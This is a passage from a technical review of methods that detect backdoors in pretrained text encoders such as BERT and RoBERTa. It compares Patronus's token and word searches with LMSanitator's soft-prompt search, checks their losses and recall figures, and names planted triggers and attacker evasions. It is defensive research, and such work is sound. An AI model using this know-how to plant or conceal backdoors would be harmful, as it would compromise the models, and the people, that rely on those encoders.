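Patronus also saves computation by building each shortlist once per update, whereas HotFlip's beam search recomputes the gradient after every swap. By the time Patronus reaches the eighth candidate, its shortlist may be out of date, because InfoNCE compares each candidate with all the others and the earlier ones may have changed. An outdated shortlist wastes evaluations but can't make the measured loss worse, because the search measures the actual loss of every combination and can leave a token unchanged.

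The greedy version lacks this protection. As published, it gives each candidate the top-scoring token that no other candidate has taken, without computing the resulting loss. In the two-dimensional example, it would choose "film". It is much faster because it needs only one gradient computation per update.

Searching for eight triggers at once takes a lot of memory if every candidate goes into every sentence, because a batch of 16 sentences becomes 144 texts, including the clean ones. Patronus instead puts a randomly chosen trigger into each sentence, so the number of texts doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Zhao and colleagues call this dynamic negative sample construction. Without it, they had to reduce the batch to two sentences, or 18 texts.

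### How many encoders and triggers Patronus finds

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether Patronus could identify poisoned encoders. They used NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2 to backdoor models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with either single tokens or whole words as triggers. Patronus detected 435 of the 436 backdoored encoders, missing only a DeBERTa model with a token-level NeuBA backdoor.

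This test is easier than it may appear because the attacks plant several triggers in each encoder and the search stops as soon as it finds one. Suppose a round finds each of six triggers with probability 0.46, the recall that Zhao and colleagues measured for POR-1 in a separate one-round test. If the outcomes were independent, the round would miss all six only 2.5% of the time. A search can therefore detect nearly every poisoned encoder while missing many of their triggers.

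Finding every trigger is a harder test. The next table shows recall, the share of planted triggers that the search found. The encoders came from 15 models, with six triggers planted in each.

| Search | Rounds | Tokens: NeuBA | Tokens: POR-1 | Tokens: POR-2 | Words: NeuBA | Words: POR-1 | Words: POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2 | 90% | 91% | 95% | 77% | 58% | 69% |
| Beam | 3 | 94% | 95% | 97% | 79% | 71% | 75% |
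| Beam | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| Greedy | 5 | 93% | 89% | 94% | 78% | 59% | 65% |

Zhao and colleagues describe 1,080 triggers, but their unrounded percentages fit totals of 429 token triggers and 440 word triggers. Presumably they left out the triggers that the attacks failed to plant. On these totals, five rounds of beam search missed 2 token triggers and 81 word triggers. They also give the average recall for word triggers as 86%, but that is the figure for NeuBA alone, and the average over the three attacks is 82%.

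The token results weaken Wei and colleagues' explanation that PICCOLO fails on poisoned encoders because the trigger lies in a small basin surrounded by peaks. If each round makes three updates with eight shortlists of five, as the settings suggest, five rounds test at most 600 replacement tokens. Together with the 40 random starting tokens, that is about 2% of BERT's vocabulary. An unguided search of that size would find a given trigger about one time in fifty, but Patronus found nearly all the triggers. The gradient at unrelated tokens must therefore provide considerable information about the trigger's location, at least with a label-free loss and several candidates. This is also the best available reason to try DBS with such a loss.

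In ablations on ten BERT and XLNet encoders with a mixture of token and word triggers, one round of search found 71% of NeuBA's triggers, 46% of POR-1's and 67% of POR-2's, while five rounds found 92%, 88% and 83%. POR-2 gained nothing after the third round, so the search seems to miss some triggers however often it restarts. Excluding words already found matters most for an encoder where the search would otherwise return to the easiest triggers each time. The extra rounds also return some words that act like triggers although nobody planted them, especially in RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

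Reducing the number of simultaneous candidates from eight to two lowered recall after five rounds to 83% for NeuBA and 71% for both versions of POR. The defender doesn't know how many triggers there are, so it is safer to search for too many than too few. Zhao and colleagues found that three updates per round gave the best balance between recall and effort.

With eight candidates, random trigger sampling cut the search time by about 40% without changing recall, which was 92%, 88% and 83% both with and without it. Zhao and colleagues write that sampling raised NeuBA recall from 83% to 92%, but that 83% comes from a search with two candidates. The gain came from using more candidates, which sampling makes practical by shortening the search.

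Patronus also works against attackers who train the outputs for different triggers to be more alike, the only evasion that leaves POR effective. It still found all the planted triggers at several strengths of this countermeasure, and Zhao and colleagues report an overall recall of 91.67%. Concentration and shift evidently guide the search well enough even when separation is weak.

The evidence on newer and larger models is less direct. For GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues report that their checks distinguished triggers from ordinary words with 95.3% accuracy, but this figure measures the checks, not the search. They also retrained the model on correctly labelled text containing the recovered triggers, which reduced the success rate of a NeuBA attack on a Twitter toxicity task from 95% to 9%, about the rate for a clean model. On bge-large-en-v1.5,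 a text embedding model, the same retraining reduced POR-1's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 6%. The search must have found enough of the triggers, or words close enough to them, for the retraining to work.

### Why whole words are harder

For trigger words that span several tokens, Patronus borrows PICCOLO's idea of a dictionary. The dictionary lists 7,000 words, each with six token slots, and fills unused slots with padding. Unlike PICCOLO, Patronus always uses one complete word for each candidate instead of a blend of words.

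The HotFlip score extends to words by adding up the slots. If the current word u has embedding e_{u,k} in slot k, and g_k is the gradient there, the score for replacing it with word w is

$$\text{score}(u\to w)=\sum_{k=1}^{6}(e_{w,k}-e_{u,k})^{\top}g_k$$

This sum estimates the effect of changing each piece while the others stay as they are, so it ignores any effect that depends on having several pieces together. A backdoor tied to a whole word may depend on exactly that. Take a trigger with two pieces, and let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how fully each piece is present. If the backdoor responds only to the combination, a simple loss is

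$$\mathcal{L}=1-ab,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=-b,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=-a$$

When neither piece is present, both slopes are 0, so the correct word gets a score of 0 even though choosing it would reduce the loss from 1 to 0. The slope for the second piece reaches −1 only once the first is fully in place. BERT splits "pulchritude" into "pu", "lch", "rit" and "ude", so three pieces would have to be in place before the gradient pointed to the fourth. Real encoders probably respond somewhat to partial triggers, since otherwise the search would find hardly any words, but the signal is weaker than for a single token.

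Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the backdoor is spread over token combinations and the gradient can't concentrate. They also cite the dictionary's mapping from words to tokens, but this probably matters less because the mapping for one chosen word is only a table lookup. The approximation error is a likelier cause, since swapping a word can make a long jump in several slots at once and the errors add up. Padding may also contribute. If an implementation masks the padding tokens, the gradient in those slots is exactly zero, so a search that starts from a short word gets no information about the later tokens of a longer one.

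The gains from beam search fit this account. After five rounds, beam search had higher POR-1 recall than greedy search by 11 percentage points for tokens and 18 for words, and higher POR-2 recall by 5 and 19. Computing the actual loss for the whole shortlist helps more when the score is less reliable. A longer shortlist would be a natural next step for words, though it would require more evaluations.

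### What a fixed dictionary cannot find

Patronus has one mode for tokens and another for words, and a defender who runs only one can miss a backdoor that the other would find. Zhao and colleagues used POR-1 to plant the triggers "dh", "vo", "cy", "ak", "ev" and "xx" in BERT. The token mode returned eight candidates, including all six triggers. On the same encoder, the word mode returned words such as "flabbergasted", "bristle" and "vilify". None of its candidates lowered the cosine similarity with the original outputs below 0.96, so it classified the encoder as clean.

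Neither mode detected any POR backdoor with the other kind of trigger. With NeuBA, the token mode detected both encoders with word triggers, and the word mode detected one of two with token triggers. Part of a trigger, or an unrelated word, was apparently enough to activate those backdoors. This would fit Wei and colleagues' suspicion that some clean sentences activate NeuBA backdoors.

A search that runs both modes can still miss the common trigger "cf". BERT splits it into two tokens, so the token mode can't represent it, and a dictionary of ordinary words is unlikely to include it. The search could then succeed only if one of the two tokens activated the backdoor alone.

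The 82% recall for words also depends on the dictionary's contents. Zhao and colleagues' triggers were names of mathematicians, such as "Riemann" and "Lagrange", and uncommon words, such as "solipsism" and "emollient". Patronus can return only words in its dictionary, so the dictionary must have included most of these. A real attacker would not choose triggers to suit the defender's dictionary. PICCOLO did much worse on words outside its own dictionary.

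A larger dictionary would help, and replacement can handle one more easily than PICCOLO can. Scoring 100,000 words with six slots each takes about 460 million multiplications, less than a fifth of what BERT-base needs for one 30-token sentence. A defender could therefore add names, technical terms and all 676 two-letter strings. But with more entries, more harmless words could take up the five places on each shortlist, and no one has published a measurement of how this affects recall.

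Each candidate in Patronus is a single token or word, so even a complete dictionary would miss a trigger phrase such as "Tell me seriously" unless one of its words works alone. Adding phrases is impractical because the number of combinations grows too fast. A 7,000-word list already produces 49 million two-word phrases.

Style-based triggers are even harder to find this way. Zeng and colleagues found no frequent phrases in text poisoned by style attacks or by attacks that use how predictable the wording is. Zhao and colleagues reply that such attacks are easy to notice in the input. They rewrote sentences in a biblical style and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between them, compared with 0.88 for ordinary sentences. That may help a developer who monitors a running system, but a defender inspecting a newly downloaded encoder has no triggered inputs to examine.

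## Searching output space for implanted vectors

Patronus has to return real tokens or words, so it can only find triggers that its vocabulary or dictionary contains. LMSanitator searches for the target vector instead, so it can use any input that makes the encoder output that vector, even one that corresponds to no text. Wei and colleagues therefore optimise a soft prompt, a short run of embedding vectors that can take any values, and keep the encoder's output rather than the prompt. DBS and PICCOLO avoid unconstrained vectors because they have to turn the result back into words.

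The optimiser still changes the input embeddings. If it could change the output directly, the search would reveal nothing about the encoder, because the optimiser could pick any distant vector, assign it to every sentence and score almost perfectly on shift and concentration. Optimising the input restricts the search to outputs that the encoder can produce. The method assumes that a backdoored encoder has few ways to send every sentence to the same distant point, and that the attacker's target vectors are the easiest of these points to reach.

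### One search run

The defender loads the suspect encoder twice and freezes both copies. The target copy receives sentences with the soft prompt inserted, and the reference copy receives the same sentences without it. Because the reference is also a copy of the suspect encoder, LMSanitator doesn't need the related clean model that AMDET uses. The reference outputs never change, so a defender could compute them once and store them. For 2,000 sentences in BERT-base, the defender would store about 1.5 million numbers.

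The prompt's seven vectors are inserted together at a random position, which lengthens "The film was slow." from seven embeddings to fourteen. In BERT-base, the search optimises 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers, compared with 305,220 for DBS. The CLS output stays in the first position, but a mask token that comes after the prompt moves seven positions to the right, so a scan for BToP has to read the output at the new position.

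A search run has these steps:

1. Copy seven consecutive rows of the embedding table into the prompt and choose a high learning rate.
2. Pass a batch of 32 sentences through both copies, then compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the prompt.
3. Update the prompt. If any entry of the gradient exceeds 0.005, cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its starting value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for two passes over the probe text. Abandon the run if it has not converged by then, and otherwise continue for two more passes.
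5. If the run succeeds, save the target copy's output as a candidate vector, together with the prompt.
6. Start the next run 70 rows further down the embedding table.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D+\lambda_{div}\mathcal{L}_{div}+\lambda_P\mathcal{L}_P$$

The distance loss 𝓛_D falls as the prompt moves the outputs away from the reference outputs, and the diversity loss 𝓛_div falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. The path loss 𝓛_P is meant to keep the search away from vectors that earlier runs found. The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5.

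Restarts are necessary because the loss surface is flat in most places. When Wei and colleagues planted a single target vector in RoBERTa-large, only about one run in 20 converged. If the runs were independent, 30 of them would find the vector with probability

$$1-0.95^{30}=0.79$$

This is close to the 77% to 80% of such encoders that LMSanitator detected with 30 runs. An encoder with six target vectors is easier to search because a run can end at any of them. Wei and colleagues took the idea of restarts from fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random inputs to see which ones make it fail. Their rule for choosing rows would start the thousandth run at row 69,930, but RoBERTa's table has only about 50,000 rows and BERT's about 30,000, so long searches have to wrap around or choose rows at random.

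The flat surface also explains the changing learning rate. Where gradients are tiny, a low rate would hardly move the prompt. Near a target vector the surface becomes steep, and large steps could jump over the low point. The search therefore cuts the rate when the gradient suddenly rises, and keeps it low for the rest of the run. In Wei and colleagues' ablation, removing this cut greatly increased the number of runs needed on RoBERTa-base, but not on BERT-base. In their searches for multiple vectors, the rate started at 0.02 for RoBERTa and 0.005 for BERT, so overshooting was probably a smaller problem for BERT.

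The published algorithm updates the prompt by plain gradient descent, which is probably a simplification. Before the cut, no entry of the gradient exceeds 0.005, so at a learning rate of 0.02 an entry of the prompt moves by at most 0.0001 per update, or 0.025 over the roughly 250 batches of a full run. Such small movements would probably rarely turn seven ordinary tokens into a working trigger. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps according to recent gradients, would move the prompt much further.

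### Working out the diversity loss

LMSanitator measures shift by mean squared error and concentration by batch entropy. Its diversity loss is the negative of that entropy. The published formula doesn't specify how the values in a batch are converted to shares, but the default threshold of −3.446 narrows the possibilities. If shares are taken across a batch of 32, identical outputs give the highest possible entropy, ln 32 = 3.466, so the diversity loss can't fall below −3.466, just under the threshold. If shares were taken across the 768 numbers of one output instead, the limit would be −ln 768, or −6.64. If they were taken across the batch but the entropies of all 768 dimensions were added rather than averaged, the limit would be about −2,660. The threshold therefore fits shares taken across the batch and entropies averaged over dimensions. The shares are most likely computed with a softmax,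 because outputs contain negative numbers and dividing them by their sum would not give valid shares.

The gap between the threshold and the limit is 0.020. The entropy of a softmax is below its maximum by about half the variance, so the threshold allows an average variance of 0.04 per dimension. If the outputs are as long as a target vector of +1s and −1s, their average variance is 1 minus the concentration, so they need a concentration of about 0.96 to pass. Shorter outputs can pass with a lower concentration, such as 0.84 at half that length.

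| Batch size | Lowest possible diversity loss | Equivalent threshold | Effect of keeping −3.446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.773 | −2.753 | No candidate can pass |
| 32 | −3.466 | −3.446 | Default |
| 64 | −4.159 | −4.139 | Even unrelated outputs can pass |

Wei and colleagues advise lowering the threshold for larger batches, which agrees with this calculation. Even at the default batch size, a program that checked the diversity loss only on the last batch would reject every candidate and report every encoder as clean, because their 2,000 sentences make 62 full batches and a last batch of only 16.

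The next table combines the two losses at their default weights, using Zhao and colleagues' cosines and the hypothetical candidates from the earlier comparison of shift and concentration. Every output is assumed to have the same norm as a vector of +1s and −1s, so the mean squared error is 2(1 − cos).

| Candidate | Distance loss | Diversity loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless word | −0.06 | −3.29 | −3.35 |
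| Moves all outputs to their average | −0.34 | −3.47 | −3.81 |
| Scatters the outputs | −1.84 | −3.31 | −5.15 |
| Real trigger | −1.84 | −3.46 | −5.30 |

The distance loss can fall by almost 2, but the diversity loss can fall by less than 0.2. This would explain why, in Wei and colleagues' experiments, the distance loss fell first and the diversity loss fell mainly in the last two passes. It also means the sum of the two losses differs little between a real trigger and a candidate that scatters the outputs, so the method needs a separate check on diversity after the search.

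Giving the diversity loss more weight than the other loss did not catch more backdoors. Wei and colleagues tested different pairs of weights, always summing to 2, on 60 clean encoders and 30 encoders with POR backdoors for each of four architectures. Equal weights missed the fewest backdoors on every architecture, though they did not always give the fewest false alarms.

The published algorithm saves a candidate if the total loss is below a threshold, −0.1 by default. If a defender copied this rule, every run would pass, because the diversity loss alone is about −3.3 before the search has made any progress. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues apply the threshold only to the distance loss.

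### Keeping the search away from known vectors

For an output F and known candidate vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, Wei and colleagues define the path loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\max_i\,\mathrm{MSE}(F,c_i)$$

and they explain that it rises as the output approaches a known vector. That is true when there is only one. With several, the formula uses the largest distance, which belongs to the known vector that is furthest away. The output can therefore return to one known vector and still get a low loss because it is far from another.

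The four-block target vectors A = (−1, −1, +1, +1), B = (−1, +1, −1, +1) and C = (−1, +1, +1, −1) show how serious this can be. The mean squared error between two such vectors is 2 if they are orthogonal and 4 if they are opposite. The table compares the published formula with a version that uses the smallest distance.

| Known vectors | Output reaches | Largest distance (published) | Smallest distance |
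|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A again | −2 | 0 |
| A and B | C, new | −2 | −2 |
| A and B | −A, new | −4 | −2 |
| A and −A | A again | −4 | 0 |
| A and −A | B, new | −2 | −2 |

When A and B are known, the published formula gives the same loss for returning to A as for finding C. When A and −A are known, it gives a lower loss for returning to A than for finding B. The second case is likely because once the search has found A, the vector furthest from it is −A. The version that uses the smallest distance always gives a lower loss for a new vector. Moving the minus sign inside the maximum, to give max(−MSE), would produce this version, but the accompanying text also describes taking the largest distance and then negating it.

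The ablation shows that a path loss helps. Wei and colleagues used POR to backdoor 30 RoBERTa-base and 30 BERT-base encoders, and counted the runs needed to find three distinct vectors. On BERT-base, LMSanitator needed 53 runs with the path loss, but without it had found only two vectors after 1,000 runs. This result doesn't show which version of the path loss the experiments used. The two versions are identical while only one vector is known, and if the first two vectors are orthogonal, the published formula still directs the search towards their opposites. The formula should make a third vector hard to find only if the first two are opposite, and even then a lucky starting point could lead to one.

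Other results suggest that repetition remained a problem. In the 20-run comparison with PICCOLO, every run on XLNet-large and XLNet-base converged, but LMSanitator found only two of the six planted vectors in each model. The published formula would make the search get stuck after two vectors if those two were opposites, though some of the other runs may have converged on vectors that nobody planted. On DeBERTa-large, LMSanitator found all six vectors in 11 convergences. Whatever the cause, a defender who implements the method should use the smallest distance, since nothing in the reasoning behind the path loss favours the largest.

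Wei and colleagues recommend a path loss weight of 0.25 to 0.5. In their tests, a larger weight made repeats less likely, but too large a weight kept runs from converging. Since squared distance has no upper limit, a heavy weight probably pushes the output ever further from the known vectors instead of towards a new one. Capping the path loss once the output is clearly different from every known vector might avoid this, but they did not test a cap.

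### How many vectors the search recovers

A defender who only wants to know whether an encoder has a backdoor can stop at the first convincing candidate. Wei and colleagues used 30 runs for that purpose. To find as many target vectors as possible, they used up to 1,000 runs and changed some settings.

| Encoder | Distance threshold: detection / vector search | Diversity threshold: detection / vector search | Learning rate: detection / vector search |
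|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | −0.1 / −0.1 | −3.446 / −3.446 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.5 / −0.1 | −3.449 / −3.446 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| BERT, both sizes | −0.2 / −0.2 | −3.446 / −3.446 | 0.002 / 0.005 |

The looser thresholds for RoBERTa-base make sense in a vector search, because the defender already knows the encoder has a backdoor and can tolerate more doubtful candidates. A planted vector of +1s and −1s should pass the distance threshold easily. If it is orthogonal to the clean output, the mean squared error between them is 1 plus the mean square of the clean output, so the distance loss is below −1.

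Wei and colleagues tested the search on 42 backdoored models built from the same twelve encoders as in the PICCOLO comparison. Twelve were backdoored with POR, twelve with its name-finding variant, ten with BToP and eight with NeuBA. The last two attacks have fewer models because BToP does not apply directly to XLNet and NeuBA failed to converge on several encoders. Each model had six triggers, for a total of 252 target vectors. With 1,000 runs per model, the search found 239 of them, a recall of 94.8%.

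This is much better than the 33 of 72 vectors that 20 runs found in the POR models, which suggests that some target vectors are far harder to reach than others. Wei and colleagues also tried ending the search after 200 consecutive runs without a new vector, and it found 228 of the 252 vectors, or 90.5%. This stopping rule works well for vectors that a run has a reasonable chance of reaching. If each run has a 1% chance of reaching a vector, 200 runs will miss it 13% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, 200 runs will miss it 82% of the time, and 1,000 runs will miss it 37% of the time. A defender therefore can't treat a long series of repeats as proof that no vectors remain, although the recall figures suggest that few would.

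Wei and colleagues also scanned two backdoored encoders that they had not trained, a RoBERTa and a BERT that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face with six triggers each. The RoBERTa triggers include "unintention", "Kinnikuman" and the string "(?,", and the BERT triggers are six mathematical symbols, including ≈ and ⊗. LMSanitator found all six target vectors in the RoBERTa and five of the six in the BERT after 1,000 runs. Patronus's dictionary of ordinary words would probably lack many of these triggers, but LMSanitator can find the target vectors without identifying the triggers.

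Wei and colleagues describe this as a real-world case study. It shows that the search works on backdoors that someone else trained, with unfamiliar triggers. But they had already studied the attack, and two encoders from the same research group provide little evidence of how well the search would find an attack of unknown design.

### Vectors that nobody planted

The search also returned distinct vectors that matched none of the planted ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that these are combinations of the attacker's target vectors. In their example, inserting the triggers "qt" and "pt" into the same sentence produced an output very similar to one of the unmatched vectors.

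This can happen because the attack's training ties each trigger to its own target vector but does not specify what the encoder should output when two triggers appear together. The encoder then produces a vector between the two targets. A soft prompt of seven vectors has room to imitate two triggers at once, since even two-token triggers would fill only four positions. The combined output is also far from the clean output and nearly the same for every sentence, so it satisfies both the distance loss and the diversity loss.

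Suppose the two triggers have the target vectors A and B, and the encoder outputs their average:

$$\frac{A+B}{2}=\frac{(-1,-1,+1,+1)+(-1,+1,-1,+1)}{2}=(-1,\,0,\,0,\,+1)$$

The average of A and B keeps the two blocks on which they agree and cancels the other two. Its cosine with each vector is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Opposite vectors such as A and −A cancel completely, so only twelve of the fifteen pairs can combine this way. Three triggers can also combine if no two have opposite vectors, which gives another eight directions. An encoder with six planted vectors could therefore produce up to twenty additional ones, if it averages them exactly.

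A combined vector is as good as a planted one for showing that the encoder has a backdoor, because it could not exist without the backdoor. However, combined vectors inflate the defender's count of triggers and prolong a search that stops after 200 runs without a new vector.

A defender could set aside candidates that lie midway between two others. This should work for the evenly spaced vectors that BToP and Wei and colleagues use, but it is less reliable for crowded sets such as POR-1's, or for vectors that an attack such as UOR learns in training, because a planted vector may happen to lie between two others. A path loss based on the smallest distance would also discourage combinations, because the average of A and B has a mean squared error of only 0.5 from each, compared with 2 for a new orthogonal vector. A shorter soft prompt would have less room for two triggers, but it might also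 fail to imitate a single long one.

### From a vector back to the trigger

A defender who knows the target vector can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, in which a developer trains only a small set of extra vectors for each task. The encoder's weights don't change, so text with a trigger still produces an output close to the target vector.

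LMSanitator compares only the signs of the output vector and a recovered vector, and treats the input as triggered if more than 80% of them match. It then deletes one word at a time and checks the output again. For "The film was cf slow.", the match remains after deleting "The", "film" or "was", but disappears after deleting "cf". If no single deletion removes the match, the method tries deleting two consecutive words, then three, up to a maximum length. The defender therefore learns the trigger's words only after an attacker has used them.

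If the search found the average of A and B but neither vector itself, the monitor would probably miss both triggers. The average would match the signs of an output near A in the two shared blocks and, by chance, about half the signs in the other two blocks, for a total of about 75%, which is below the cut-off.

False matches on clean text seem to be rare. In Wei and colleagues' examples, triggered inputs usually match on more than 90% of signs and clean inputs on less than 70%. They calculate that a clean output in a base-size encoder would pass the 80% cut-off with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶, but this treats the 768 signs as independent coin tosses. Independent tosses would almost never produce a match rate above 57%, so if clean inputs come anywhere near 70%, the signs are clearly not independent and the true probability must be much higher.

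The monitor cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in 50 of 72 combinations of attack, encoder and task, and to below 1% in 40 of those 50. However, Wei and colleagues first added any planted vectors that the search had missed to the monitor's list. These results therefore measure how well the monitor works with a complete list, which a defender relying on the search alone might not have.

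## Deciding whether a candidate is a backdoor

LMSanitator and Patronus return the best candidates they can find, even when the encoder is clean. A defender therefore needs rules for rejecting candidates and needs to know how often those rules fail.

### Why a low loss is not proof

A soft prompt can have a low loss without any backdoor, because its vectors don't have to correspond to any text. The optimiser can push some entries far beyond the values in the embedding table, and Wei and colleagues warn that these extreme inputs can produce abnormal outputs even without a backdoor. An attacker couldn't use such a prompt, because no sentence produces those vectors.

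Real tokens can have strong effects too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, searched the vocabularies of 40 public text-embedding models for what they call sticky tokens. A token t is sticky if inserting n copies of it into any sentence x′ gives that sentence nearly the same similarity to every sentence x:

$$\big|\cos\big(f(x),\,f(x'\oplus t^{n})\big)-u\big|\le\varepsilon$$

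Here u is the average cosine between the model's token embeddings, and ε is a tolerance set for each model. With eight copies, the search found 868 sticky tokens, between 2 and 103 per model. In the base version of Sentence-T5, "lucrarea" pulled the similarity of sentence pairs to about 0.8, while "and" had much less effect. Sticky tokens in that model received unusually high attention in the middle layers. About 7% of the 868 were special tokens such as CLS and SEP, so a search for triggers should exclude special tokens from its vocabulary.

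Like a trigger, a sticky token affects every sentence in much the same way, but it doesn't necessarily move the output far. If the definition also holds for a sentence paired with itself, the shift is 1 − u, or about 0.2 in Sentence-T5, compared with 0.92 for the trigger in Zhao and colleagues' backdoored BERT. In a model with a u of 0.3, the shift would be 0.7, much closer to a backdoor's. Chen and colleagues did not measure how a single copy would score on either scan. But LMSanitator's prompt has seven vectors, enough room for nearly as many copies as Chen and colleagues used.

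Classifiers have natural triggers that work as well as planted ones. Tao and colleagues searched 14 normally trained text models and found a trigger in each that was at most ten words long and worked on more than 80% of inputs. The classifiers' output layers may contribute to this, so encoders without them may have fewer natural triggers.

Natural backdoors appear to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three image classifiers and tried them on others trained on the same images. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. They argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, which is reasonable for a classifier, since an attacker can use either. But a defender may also want to know whether to trust the model's publisher, and a natural trigger is not evidence of tampering.

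### How the two methods filter candidates

LMSanitator first requires a candidate's distance loss to fall below a threshold. It then discards the candidate if any entry of its soft prompt lies outside the range of values in the embedding table. Finally, it discards candidates whose diversity loss is too high. LMSanitator flags the encoder if at least one candidate from 30 search runs survives.

The range check removes only extreme prompts. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, −1) and (3, 3). The first coordinate ranges from 0 to 3 and the second from −1 to 3, so the vector (0, 3) passes even though no mixture of the four embeddings could produce it. DBS restricts its search to the convex hull of the embeddings, which covers half of the permitted rectangle in this example but a vanishingly small share of the permitted region in 768 dimensions.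 However, a tighter check might reject useful candidates, because LMSanitator's prompts only have to imitate a trigger's effect.

Patronus tests real tokens or words, so it needs no range check. It accepts a candidate if its shift is above 0.6 (an average cosine similarity below 0.4 with the original outputs) and its concentration is above 0.9.

The two methods' thresholds are easier to compare on the same scale. If an output's squared entries average 1, as they do for a target vector of +1s and −1s, the mean squared error is twice the shift, and the diversity threshold converts to a concentration as before.

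| Rule | Minimum shift | Minimum concentration |
|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator, RoBERTa-large | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| LMSanitator, BERT (both sizes) | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| LMSanitator, RoBERTa-base | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Patronus | 0.60 | 0.90 |

LMSanitator requires higher concentration but very little shift. In a clean encoder whose sentence outputs have an average pairwise cosine of 0.64, a candidate that moved every output to the average direction would have a shift of about 0.20 and a concentration of 1. It would pass LMSanitator's thresholds for BERT and RoBERTa-large but fail Patronus's. Raising LMSanitator's minimum shift would exclude such candidates and should exclude few real POR backdoors, whose target vectors usually lie much further from clean outputs.

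LMSanitator's thresholds also depend on the length of the output vector. Some text-embedding models scale their outputs to length 1, which limits the mean squared error between two 768-dimensional outputs to 4/768, or about 0.005. Every candidate would then fail even the loosest distance threshold, so a backdoored model would look clean. A defender can avoid this by reading the output before it is scaled or by using cosine thresholds.

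An attacker can weaken the concentration test by training the triggered outputs to scatter. But when Wei and colleagues did this strongly enough to halve LMSanitator's detection rate for POR, the share of inputs classified under the trigger's intended label fell from 99% to 38%.

### LMSanitator's test on 960 models

Wei and colleagues tested these rules on 480 clean and 480 backdoored models. They made the clean ones by fine-tuning four public encoders on six classification datasets with 20 random seeds each. They made the backdoored ones with four attacks, 30 models for each combination of attack and encoder. Each backdoored model had six triggers drawn from a pool of 200, half of them single words and half two-word phrases.

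In the table, "flagged" counts clean models that LMSanitator classified as backdoored, and "missed" counts backdoored models that it classified as clean. The last two columns cover the name-finding variant of POR.

| Encoder | CLS: flagged | CLS: POR missed | CLS: NeuBA missed | Mask: flagged | Mask: BToP missed | Ordinary tokens: flagged | Ordinary tokens: POR variant missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
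| RoBERTa-large | 7/60 | 2/30 | 11/30 | 1/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 13/30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9/60 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 | 0/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
| BERT-large | 8/60 | 0/30 | 5/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 |
| BERT-base | 0/60 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 |
| Total | 24/240 | 2/120 | 18/120 | 4/120 | 1/120 | 1/120 | 19/120 |

In total, the scan raised 29 false alarms and missed 40 backdoored models, which agrees with the published accuracy of 92.8%. It flagged 91.7% of the backdoored models (its recall). The paper reports 93.3% accuracy for ordinary tokens in RoBERTa-base, but one error in 60 models gives 98.3%.

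Of the 40 misses, 37 involved NeuBA or the name-finding variant of POR, and 35 were on large encoders, including 27 on RoBERTa-large. Wei and colleagues conclude that searches converge less easily on larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LMSanitator missed only three of the 120 large models with POR or BToP backdoors. Wei and colleagues also suspect that clean sentences trigger the NeuBA backdoor, which would reduce the measured shift and may explain some of the NeuBA misses.

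Of the 29 false alarms, 24 came from the CLS output, where LMSanitator flagged 10% of clean models. The way Wei and colleagues made those models may have contributed, because training a sentence classifier groups the CLS outputs by label. A prompt that strongly suggests one label could then move many sentences into the same group without any backdoor. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an encoder fresh from pretraining might cause fewer false alarms.

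The recommendation to use more search runs on large models and fewer on small ones rests partly on the view that false alarms are a problem of base models. The counts don't support that view, since 16 of the false alarms were on large models and 13 on base models. More runs would also give a clean encoder more chances to produce a passing candidate. On the two large encoders, 30 runs missed 27% of NeuBA backdoors and flagged 12.5% of clean models at the CLS output. If the models were all alike and the runs independent, 60 runs would cut the misses to 7% but raise the false alarms to 23%.

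### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Half the models in this test had backdoors, but the share in a public repository is probably much lower. Suppose it is 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged encoder has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.917}{0.01\times0.917+0.99\times0.060}\approx0.13$$

Among 10,000 encoders, the scan would flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 598 of the 9,900 clean ones. A defender who treated every flag as proof of a backdoor would be wrong 87% of the time. The probability that a flagged encoder has a backdoor would be 63% if 1 encoder in 10 had one, and 1.5% if 1 in 1,000 did.

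A clean result is more informative. Of the roughly 9,300 encoders that the scan doesn't flag, about eight would have a backdoor, or 1 in 1,100. The scan is therefore better for clearing encoders than for accusing a publisher. A clean result is less reassuring for an encoder like RoBERTa-large, where LMSanitator missed more than a fifth of the backdoored models.

These calculations assume that the defender knows which output the attacker targeted. Scanning all three outputs would raise the false-alarm rate to about 14% if the errors were independent. With the same recall, only about 6% of flagged encoders would then have a backdoor.

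### Label-free scans still need calibration

Wei and colleagues chose the thresholds and learning rate for each architecture using five models they had trained with BToP backdoors. The search uses no labels, but its decision rule therefore depends on examples of known backdoors. BToP also had the fewest misses, 1 in 120. The two misses for POR suggest that the settings can carry over to another attack, but the many more misses for NeuBA and the name-finding variant show that a defender can't rely on this.

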